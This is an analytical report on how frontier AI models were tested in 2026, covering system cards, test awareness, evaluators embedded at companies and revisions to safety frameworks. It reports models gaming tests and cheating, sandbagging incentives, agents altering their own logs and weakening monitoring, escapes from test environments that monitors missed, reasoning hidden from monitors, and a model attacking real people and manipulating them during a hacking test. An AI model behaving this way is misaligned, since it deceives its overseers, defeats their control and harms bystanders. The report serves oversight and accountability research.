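The gap between the leading companies and the rest remained wide. Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 covers biology, hacking, honesty, cheating during training and escapes from test environments. The card also applies to Claude Fable 5.2, the same model with stricter safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review by a writer who goes through most major system cards, quotes the card's biology section at length.

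Anthropic went beyond multiple-choice questions by having teams use the model on two research tasks, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic wrote that the model made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating how new an idea was.

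A reader learns much more from this than from a quiz score, although the time savings are estimates by graders and participants. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the company's second biological threshold. Mowshowitz agreed but asked what higher number would have triggered it, which was still unstated eighteen months after the o3 report.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra is similarly broad. Mowshowitz's review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), has separate sections on biological threats, hacking, AI self-improvement, resistance to attempts to get past safeguards, and OpenAI's internal use of the model.

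Companies have also published unfavorable findings about their own models, which they are unlikely to have staged for show. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI reported a marked decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had tried to alter their own activity logs and weaken the monitoring of its internal systems.

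xAI and the leading Chinese developers published much less about testing their models, which is why they received low grades for risk assessment in the AI Safety Index. Some of the public evidence on the Chinese models came from outside researchers, who found that these models could also often detect when they were being tested.

### When a model suspects a test

Many safety tests put a model in an invented situation, such as an office where it could read private files, and record what it does. The result is useful only if the model would act the same way in a real office. A model that recognizes the test might behave better than usual, as the teachers in the study by Duncan and co-authors did when they put on a "dog and pony show" for their evaluators.

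Models now commonly recognize that they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several properties that allow people to oversee models are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网 reports. Gemini 4 Argon noted in its written reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

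Anthropic also used a stricter measure, inspecting the model's internal activity for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. It found such signs in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the card barely estimates whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers cannot correct the audit results for any distortion.

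Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months. Constantin (2026) reported in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that the research lab behind the finding had tested models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The evidence on how models' behaviour changes when they suspect a test is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher who writes as peralice gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. That sentence cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. If 34% were the rate in ordinary use, a company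 that tested Fable 5.2 only with that sentence would find about a fifth of the cheating.

The researcher did the work in a couple of days, called it very tentative, and deliberately picked the wording change that seemed most telling. However, another observation also suggests that Fable 5.2 may have become better at avoiding traps without becoming much more honest. It cheated in only about 10% of runs across a larger set of such traps, a third of Opus 5.5's rate, but it did exploit the flaws in an ordinary programming task that was not built as a trap.

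*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed its results, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. A model that misjudges the purpose of a test can therefore look more dangerous than it is.

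A model can also behave harmfully while believing that a situation is unreal. In July 2026, during one of the British institute's hacking evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The investigators recommended that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning suggests that it thinks nothing is real.

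When a model suspects it is being tested, a good result may overstate how well it behaves, and testers should not dismiss a bad result as play-acting. The problem mainly affects tests of behaviour. Suspicion would distort a test of biological knowledge only if the model deliberately gave worse answers than it could.

A company can run every behaviour test it promised, hire skilled testers and publish accurate scores, and still learn little about how the model will act in real use. This is what Bromley and Powell call means-ends decoupling. Running more tests of the same kind would not help, because the model could recognize those too. The developer would have to measure how much recognizing a test changes the model's behaviour, for example by changing what the model believes about its situation or by comparing tests with real use, as OpenAI says it has begun to do.

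The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should depend less on tests before release and more on staged release and live monitoring. Monitoring real work avoids much of the problem of artificial test situations. However, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the British institute's warning, found that some of the properties monitors rely on were weakening faster than expected.

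Reading a model's written reasoning is one of the main ways testers notice that it suspects it is being tested. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote much less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

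Monitors that watched only a model's actions did not reliably catch escapes. In the most weakly protected of the institute's simulated environments, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so about one run in six ended in an undetected escape. Monitors still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

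## What outside testers were allowed to do and whether companies acted on it

Outsiders can check a company's account of its own tests only as far as the company lets them. In 2024 and 2025, companies often gave testers a short time with a nearly finished model. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let testers work on their premises, with access to unreleased models and internal records. Both companies can still remove confidential evidence from what the testers publish. There is little public evidence that developers consistently fix the problems outsiders find.

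### How the terms of a test shape its result

Developers and outside testers normally sign a private contract that covers which version of the model the testers get, how long they can test it, whether its safeguards are on and what they may publish.

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, thinks this is too late because a model can do harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor. Much of the danger also depends on how the company monitors its models, which nobody can judge by testing the model alone. Apollo was preparing to place its own staff inside developers when it published this argument, so it had an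 interest in the conclusion.

Money and time also affect what testers find. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the UK's AI Security Institute raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. A tester who could afford only the smaller budget would have underestimated the model's hacking ability.

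Rushed testing can also overestimate a model's abilities. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after reviewers discounted the successes the model achieved by cheating.

Whether testers need a model with its safeguards on depends on what they are testing. A test of dangerous knowledge needs a version that rarely refuses, because refusals conceal what the model knows. Testing the safeguards requires leaving them on and using testers as skilled as real attackers. The British institute's experts found a single method that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI cites this result as a reason to test against strong attackers, because a weaker team might have reported that the safeguards held.

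Since GPT-5, OpenAI has also let METR and Apollo read models' written reasoning where they need it. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on purpose by telling it that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in a comparison condition. Apollo would have had much less reason for caution if it had seen only the answers.

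*Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in outside evaluation, describes the tension between evaluators' need for access and companies' wish to keep their systems proprietary. It proposes privacy for both sides. Testers need it too, because a developer that sees their questions in advance could train a model to answer them.

### Early access and short deadlines

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the British government announced that leading developers would work with governments to test models before release. The following April, Politico reported that most of them had still not given the UK's new institute (now the AI Security Institute) early access to their latest models. The institute had been hiring quickly, and in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* it described its evaluation team as one of the largest in the world. But it could not test an unreleased model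 without the developer's cooperation, which no law required.

Outside testers' access to models improved. By the end of 2024, the UK and US AI Safety Institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

OpenAI says outside teams have tested its early checkpoints since GPT-4, which came out four months before the White House commitments. It describes this work as open-ended, meaning that the teams choose their own methods. For GPT-5, they examined areas such as hacking, deception, the model's ability to work independently for long periods, and how it plans laboratory experiments.

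In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR, which tested o3 and o4-mini before release, had complained publicly of having less time than with earlier models such as o1. METR thought the models would probably have scored higher if it had spent longer trying to get their best performance. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

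A few months later, OpenAI said in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that outside testers had received both early checkpoints of o3 and the final launch candidates. This does not contradict METR's account, because testers can receive the right versions of a model and still have too little time to study them. o3 would have passed a checklist that covered only whether outsiders had tested it before release.

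### Reviews of companies' own arguments

METR also began reviewing companies' arguments that their models were safe. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees.

In early 2026, METR reviewed two versions of an Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) found that the first version generally presented its evidence clearly. A review in May was harsher. To assess the risks of letting AI do its research, Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey's sample was too small, its questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility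 that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

Anthropic invited criticism from METR and gave it confidential material. METR then said publicly that the company's argument was inadequate, which a company seeking only symbolic compliance would not want. But METR was criticizing the reasoning, and a developer can accept such criticism without changing the model.

Another pilot assessed companies instead of single products. Each participating developer gave METR its most capable internal models and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public report, which could include non-public facts only if the company that supplied them had approved their disclosure. Because the exercise does not depend on a launch date, it can cover a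 model that a company uses internally for months and never sells.

### METR's staff at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

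A team from METR began work soon afterwards, Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions, but it can require redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

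Three weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers move faster.

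METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. This requires a lot of trust, because METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways.

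On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models had been low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders would have had trouble reaching this view from the public version of the report alone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the public and private versions. Anthropic publicly reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

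Both versions can be accurate, but each gives readers a different impression of how close the company was to a factor of two. METR's access let it correct that impression, which is a benefit even though the public did not get the evidence.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff for the job, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has given METR.

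The objection about authority is hard to answer, because a bank supervisor has legal powers and METR has only a contract. The evidence on independence is more favourable to METR, which publicly disagreed with Anthropic in May and again in November. Neither disagreement required METR to recommend that Anthropic stop a release, so its independence has not yet been severely tested.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

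On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's pledge. Two months later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) noted that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab and one of the assessors, wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

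Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually detailed terms. For six weeks from early December 2026, Transluce staff may study a few models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and read the models' raw reasoning. They will assess how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for higher scores. They may also see selected internal tests, many records from earlier training and testing, and OpenAI's written arguments that its models are safe.

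OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on any request for more access, and Transluce will report which requests it granted and refused. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and the agreement forbids publishing results about internal-only models. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where Transluce can also take disputes.

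This ban removes one of the main advantages of being inside the company. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed serious deception in an unreleased model, it could tell the committee but not the public. The public would have to rely on the committee to act.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the systems that keep them under control. The team will look at whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has already happened inside OpenAI and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

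Apollo will publish two reports under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learned from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but it also gives the company some control over whether Apollo can publish an employee's account of, say, a skipped test.

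| Tester and developer | What the testers examine | Access | Limits on what they publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and practices | Employee-like access for six staff | Anthropic can redact but not veto; METR can disclose the effect of redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models undermine human control | Six people for four months; selected models and training records | OpenAI can request redactions; employees' statements need confirmation |
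| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected tests | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and later its monitoring | Samples of checkpoints, test records and monitoring data from that run | OpenAI can redact and request delays |
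| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers working inside OpenAI | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

METR can set its own priorities within the training run it and OpenAI agreed on. It can search for failures that OpenAI's existing monitors missed, so it could find problems the company doesn't already know about.

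Goodfire's work looks less like outside assessment because its main audience is OpenAI's own staff, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. He still considers all four organizations credible and is glad that OpenAI is doing this voluntarily. But he objects that OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger promise. The accord asks for one "independent external auditor or evaluator", and OpenAI has plausibly met that part before the 31 December deadline. The pilot falls short of Altman's pledge, though this may be temporary, since OpenAI intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027.

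### Who pays the testers

Developers still run most published tests themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organization that ran it. Of 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. There were few outside testers, several companies used the same ones, and some received money from the developers they were helping to evaluate. The outside testers' funding came disproportionately from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

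Because the field is small, one evaluator's faulty method can affect the published record of several companies. A tester that loses access to one of the big developers also has few others to turn to, which could make it reluctant to offend them.

METR says it depends on donations, although companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. It announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it is not short of money for a nonprofit. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks.

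Anthropic has also partnered with Accenture, a large consulting firm. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity for such evaluations. Accenture's staff will red-team models and test their safeguards. The firm also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. Anthropic says a good evaluator should not hold shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially or operationally. A long joint investment does not obviously break that rule, but it gives Accenture a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

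Anthropic acknowledged that independent evaluation had no settled funding system and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report. None of the late-2026 arrangements copies the reforms in Gujarat, where researchers assigned pollution auditors at random and a central fund paid them. METR is funded by donations, so it does not depend on fees, but developers still decide which evaluators get access.

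### Outside testing at other developers

Few other companies give outside testers comparable access. METR lists Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, as partners in its pilot risk assessments, but not xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai. The unlisted companies may have hired other testers, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found little or no public evidence of serious testing at most of them in their summer 2026 grading.

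The same reviewers had faulted OpenAI for outside tests that finished late, and almost every developer for lacking an independent review of its evaluations. Transluce's pilot attempts such a review by examining the quality of OpenAI's tests. Google DeepMind and Meta answered the institute's survey, but neither has announced anything like the embedded teams at Anthropic and OpenAI.

### A count of companies' responses

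Access is useful only if somebody acts on the results. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler tried to measure how often companies act on them.

The four researchers collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, from which the researchers picked out 211 adverse ones. Each adverse finding rested on evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that might be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

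Using the companies' frameworks makes it harder for a developer to object that the researchers invented the standard. It may also make the count too low, because most frameworks cover only a few types of risk.

Using a further set of criteria, fixed in advance, the researchers identified 179 findings of significant risk. For each, they looked for a company response that was specific, proportionate and publicly documented. The response had to be a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to state that it was responding to the finding. They found such a response to 25 findings and none to the other 154 (86.0%).

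The 86% of serious findings with no adequate response on record may include some that companies fixed or had good reason not to act on. Suppose a university team shows in March that a model gives useful help with a chemical weapon, and in May the developer releases an update that refuses such requests. If the developer never mentions the university, the study records no adequate response. The developer may have found the problem itself, credited its own staff with the fix, or wanted to avoid drawing attention to an attack that still works on older versions. In other cases, the company may have done nothing because it had already withdrawn the model or could not reproduce the result.

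Relying on published reports could also bias the count. Testers with privileged access often tell the developer about a problem before release, and the developer can fix it before anyone publishes. Some of the most effective outside tests might therefore leave no adverse finding to count. Companies have also had less time to respond to findings published in the summer of 2026 than to those from 2023.

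Companies could have responded adequately to a majority of the 179 serious findings only if they dealt with at least 65 of the 154 apparent failures (42%) without properly documenting it. This is possible, but nobody outside the companies can confirm it. If they had fixed a quarter of the 154 this way, about 65% of the serious findings would still have gone without an adequate response.

Casper and colleagues at the Belfer Center conclude that there is limited public evidence that companies respond consistently to outside testing in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. This is still a serious criticism, because companies ask the public to treat outside testing as a reason for trust. A developer that fixes a problem could support that trust by crediting the tester in one sentence of a system card. Meyer and Rowan would have expected this lack of evidence, since they thought organizations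 collect little information about results and avoid inspection that might expose failures. But a busy engineering team that fixes faults and never writes about them would also leave little public evidence.

Governments responded only slightly more often. The researchers found some documented effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%, and only one case involved binding action. After comparing AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, they recommend that AI adopt similar formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. A company would have to answer a serious finding, and someone would later check that the fix worked.

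### A repair and an investigation

Some company responses to outside testing are well documented. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with another weakness, the flaws could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day of receiving the center's report.

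This is the kind of response the Belfer researchers were looking for, and it was unusually easy to make. Software companies have long repaired security flaws that outsiders report, and engineers can check whether a repair works. Keeping the promise was also in OpenAI's own interest, as preventing accidents is for chemical companies, because customers would blame it for a break-in.

A harder problem arose in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders during the British institute's hacking test. Moody described agents in the same incident inventing human identities to manipulate people. The institute was also at fault, because it had left the internet connection on and switched off the model's hacking safeguards. It reported that no harm resulted.

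Anthropic investigated and in October published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, which called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute's investigators had recommended that evaluators treat bad behaviour in tests as evidence about the model, and Anthropic did so rather than simply blaming the institute's test environment.

Under the Belfer study's definition, an investigation alone is not a response, because it does not change the model, add a safeguard or restrict access. That seems too strict here, because nobody can repair a tendency towards dishonesty in a day, and a company that announced a quick fix would deserve suspicion. When the institute later replayed the situation with newer Claude models, they attacked less often. Their outputs also more often included remarks that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the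 improvement would carry over to real use.

### The case for auditing whole companies

Pre-release tests and occasional reviews leave much of a developer's conduct unexamined. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a more demanding system before the embedded teams existed. Auditors with deep, secure access to non-public information would verify a company's claims about safety and security and judge its systems and practices against outside standards.

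Verifying a company's claims would reveal whether it had run the tests it reported. Judging its practices could reveal that the tests were real but too weak to find anything, as with Northmere, the invented developer. The only check the 2026 accord clearly requires is that controls are "operating as intended".

The proposal would extend audits beyond products on sale to models in internal use, information security and the way managers make decisions about safety. It grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels:

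- AAL-1 corresponds to the best practice of early 2026. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly speak only about a particular system. The proposal recommends this as a minimum for frontier AI.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at risks across the company. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
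- AAL-3 takes still less on trust. Neither the technology nor the organizations needed for it were ready.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter. It was also not yet feasible.

METR's work at Anthropic has some features of AAL-2, because METR's staff can see internal information and have assessed the company's practices as well as its models. Transluce had six weeks with selected tests, which looks closer to AAL-1. No arrangement in late 2026 comes close to the level at which an auditor could rule out that a developer was hiding something important.

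Brundage and colleagues also worry that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise", the danger Wijen saw in strict, uniform standards. They want auditors to choose their own measures, and they want conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change, since a finding about an AI system that was accurate when made may mislead people within days or weeks. They also say that companies should not be able to shop for a lenient auditor, and that staff should have to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. A separate body would inspect the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit American public companies.

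Many of the proposal's 48 authors have a stake in it. They include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work and influence from more auditing, as well as Casper, who later led the Belfer study. But the proposal openly acknowledges the conflict of interest when companies pay their own auditors, and it calls for urgent work on other ways to fund audits. Not all of the authors endorse every claim in it.

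Auditors may not yet know how to check the most important claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that outside verification is valuable but that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" implies a more developed science than exists. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims about this risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Even an auditor with complete access would have to make a judgement. If the auditor could not publish its evidence, other researchers could not challenge that judgement or develop a better method.

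### When the industry wants outside assessment

The leading developers see a narrower role for outsiders. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry association, members' internal teams first assess what a model can do and then whether its safeguards are adequate. Outsiders can support either stage by confirming a result, applying an independent method or supplying expertise that the company lacks. The forum recommends such support "where appropriate", a qualifier that developers also obtained in the Paris declaration of November 2026.

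Letting companies decide when they need outside testing has some merit. A government laboratory that works with classified information about weapons can ask questions that a software company cannot, while outside testing may add little for a routine update to an old model. But a company is least likely to notice that it needs an outside check when it is wrongly confident in its own judgment.

OpenAI has asked evaluators to explain which claim their test supports, what budget and software they used, and whether cheating, refusals or leaked answers distorted the result. These requests are sensible, and many system cards do not meet them. OpenAI also advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models, and asks those who measure dangerous abilities to run at least one baseline test through Codex, its own software for AI agents. This makes inexperienced testers less likely to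 underestimate a model, but it also gives OpenAI a say in how outsiders test its models, which the auditing proposal would leave to the auditor.

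## How companies rewrote their safety frameworks

The Seoul commitments left each company to write and revise its own safety framework. Anthropic published nine versions of its framework between September 2023 and July 2026, and OpenAI replaced its own in April 2025. Over those years the companies promised more reporting, more outside review and tests for more kinds of danger. But they also loosened their promises to stop, often shortly before the old wording would have started to constrain them.

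### Anthropic's original promise

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It put its models at the time in level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Each higher level required stronger security and stricter controls on use.

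Anthropic promised in its safety policy to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called this promise perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

To keep that promise, Anthropic would test every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that accounts for better techniques. It aimed to design tests that would detect a model while it was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute away from being dangerous. If a model narrowly escaped detection, its effective compute could then grow fourfold before the next test and the model would still fall short of the danger level.

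If a test gave a warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If it found that the test was too sensitive, it could write a better one, but it had to update the published policy before resuming training.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic also wrote that it would not treat a catastrophic risk from its own models as acceptable just because other companies' models posed one too. It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state racing towards global catastrophe. Even then, it would loosen its rules only after consulting governments and would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible.

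### Eight revisions in three years

Anthropic's first rewrite, in October 2024, mainly concerned testing. The company stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because they might miss new dangers or give a warning too early. Staff now had to make a positive case that a model was well short of each threshold. Anthropic also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over good ones.

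Anthropic admitted at the same time that it had not fully followed the old rules. It had finished its latest round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and in one area the company had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. It dropped the margin from the new version because nobody knew how to calculate it with confidence.

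The new burden of proof in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was stricter in one way, because the company would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless staff could show it was safely below. Anthropic applied this kind of caution when it turned on stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026 as version 3.0 and has since amended that version four times. The table compares the first policy with the latest, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's board.

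| | September 2023 | Changes in 2024 and 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests required | Tests chosen in advance, designed to raise the alarm early | A positive case that the model is well below each threshold | Test results and a full argument about risk, in published Risk Reports |
| How often | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Every fourfold increase, or six months of improvements | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analysis of significantly more capable models |
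| Threshold for action | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or half of the self-replication tasks | Self-replication prompts only more testing; new thresholds for weapons and AI research | Four thresholds, covering known weapons, new weapons, sabotage by AI and automated research |
| Promise to pause | Pause or delay whenever safeguards fall behind | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards, with interim measures allowed | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors; free to pause in others |
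| Who may override | Board approves policy changes after consulting the Trust; emergency loosening after consulting governments | Wider duties for the official in charge of the policy; more internal criticism and expert advice | Chief executive and that official decide; board and Trust must also approve if the case relies heavily on comparison with rivals |

The threshold for automated research has been the hardest to define. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the rate of progress in AI. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

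In July 2026 Anthropic revised its definition of the threshold again. Under the new definition, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools only keep progress at its usual speed as other sources of progress run out, even if people would have achieved far less without the tools. Anthropic argued that such a trend might simply continue, and that the threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway acceleration.

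### Promises that depend on competitors

Since version 3.0 of its safety framework, Anthropic has separated the measures it plans to take on its own from those it thinks the whole industry needs. It wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". Some of its promises depend on what competitors do, and these apply once a model has crossed the threshold for automated research.

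If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Suppose Anthropic and three rivals all have models this capable, and two of the rivals have contained the risk but the third has not. Anthropic has no lead and cannot show that all its competitors are careful, so neither promise applies. One careless company is enough to release Anthropic from its duty to delay. A lack of information can also release it, because both promises require good evidence about rivals, and Anthropic concedes that it will often not have that evidence.

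OpenAI's April 2025 clause has the opposite default, keeping safeguards in place unless a rival's conduct gives OpenAI a reason to relax them. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall danger, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

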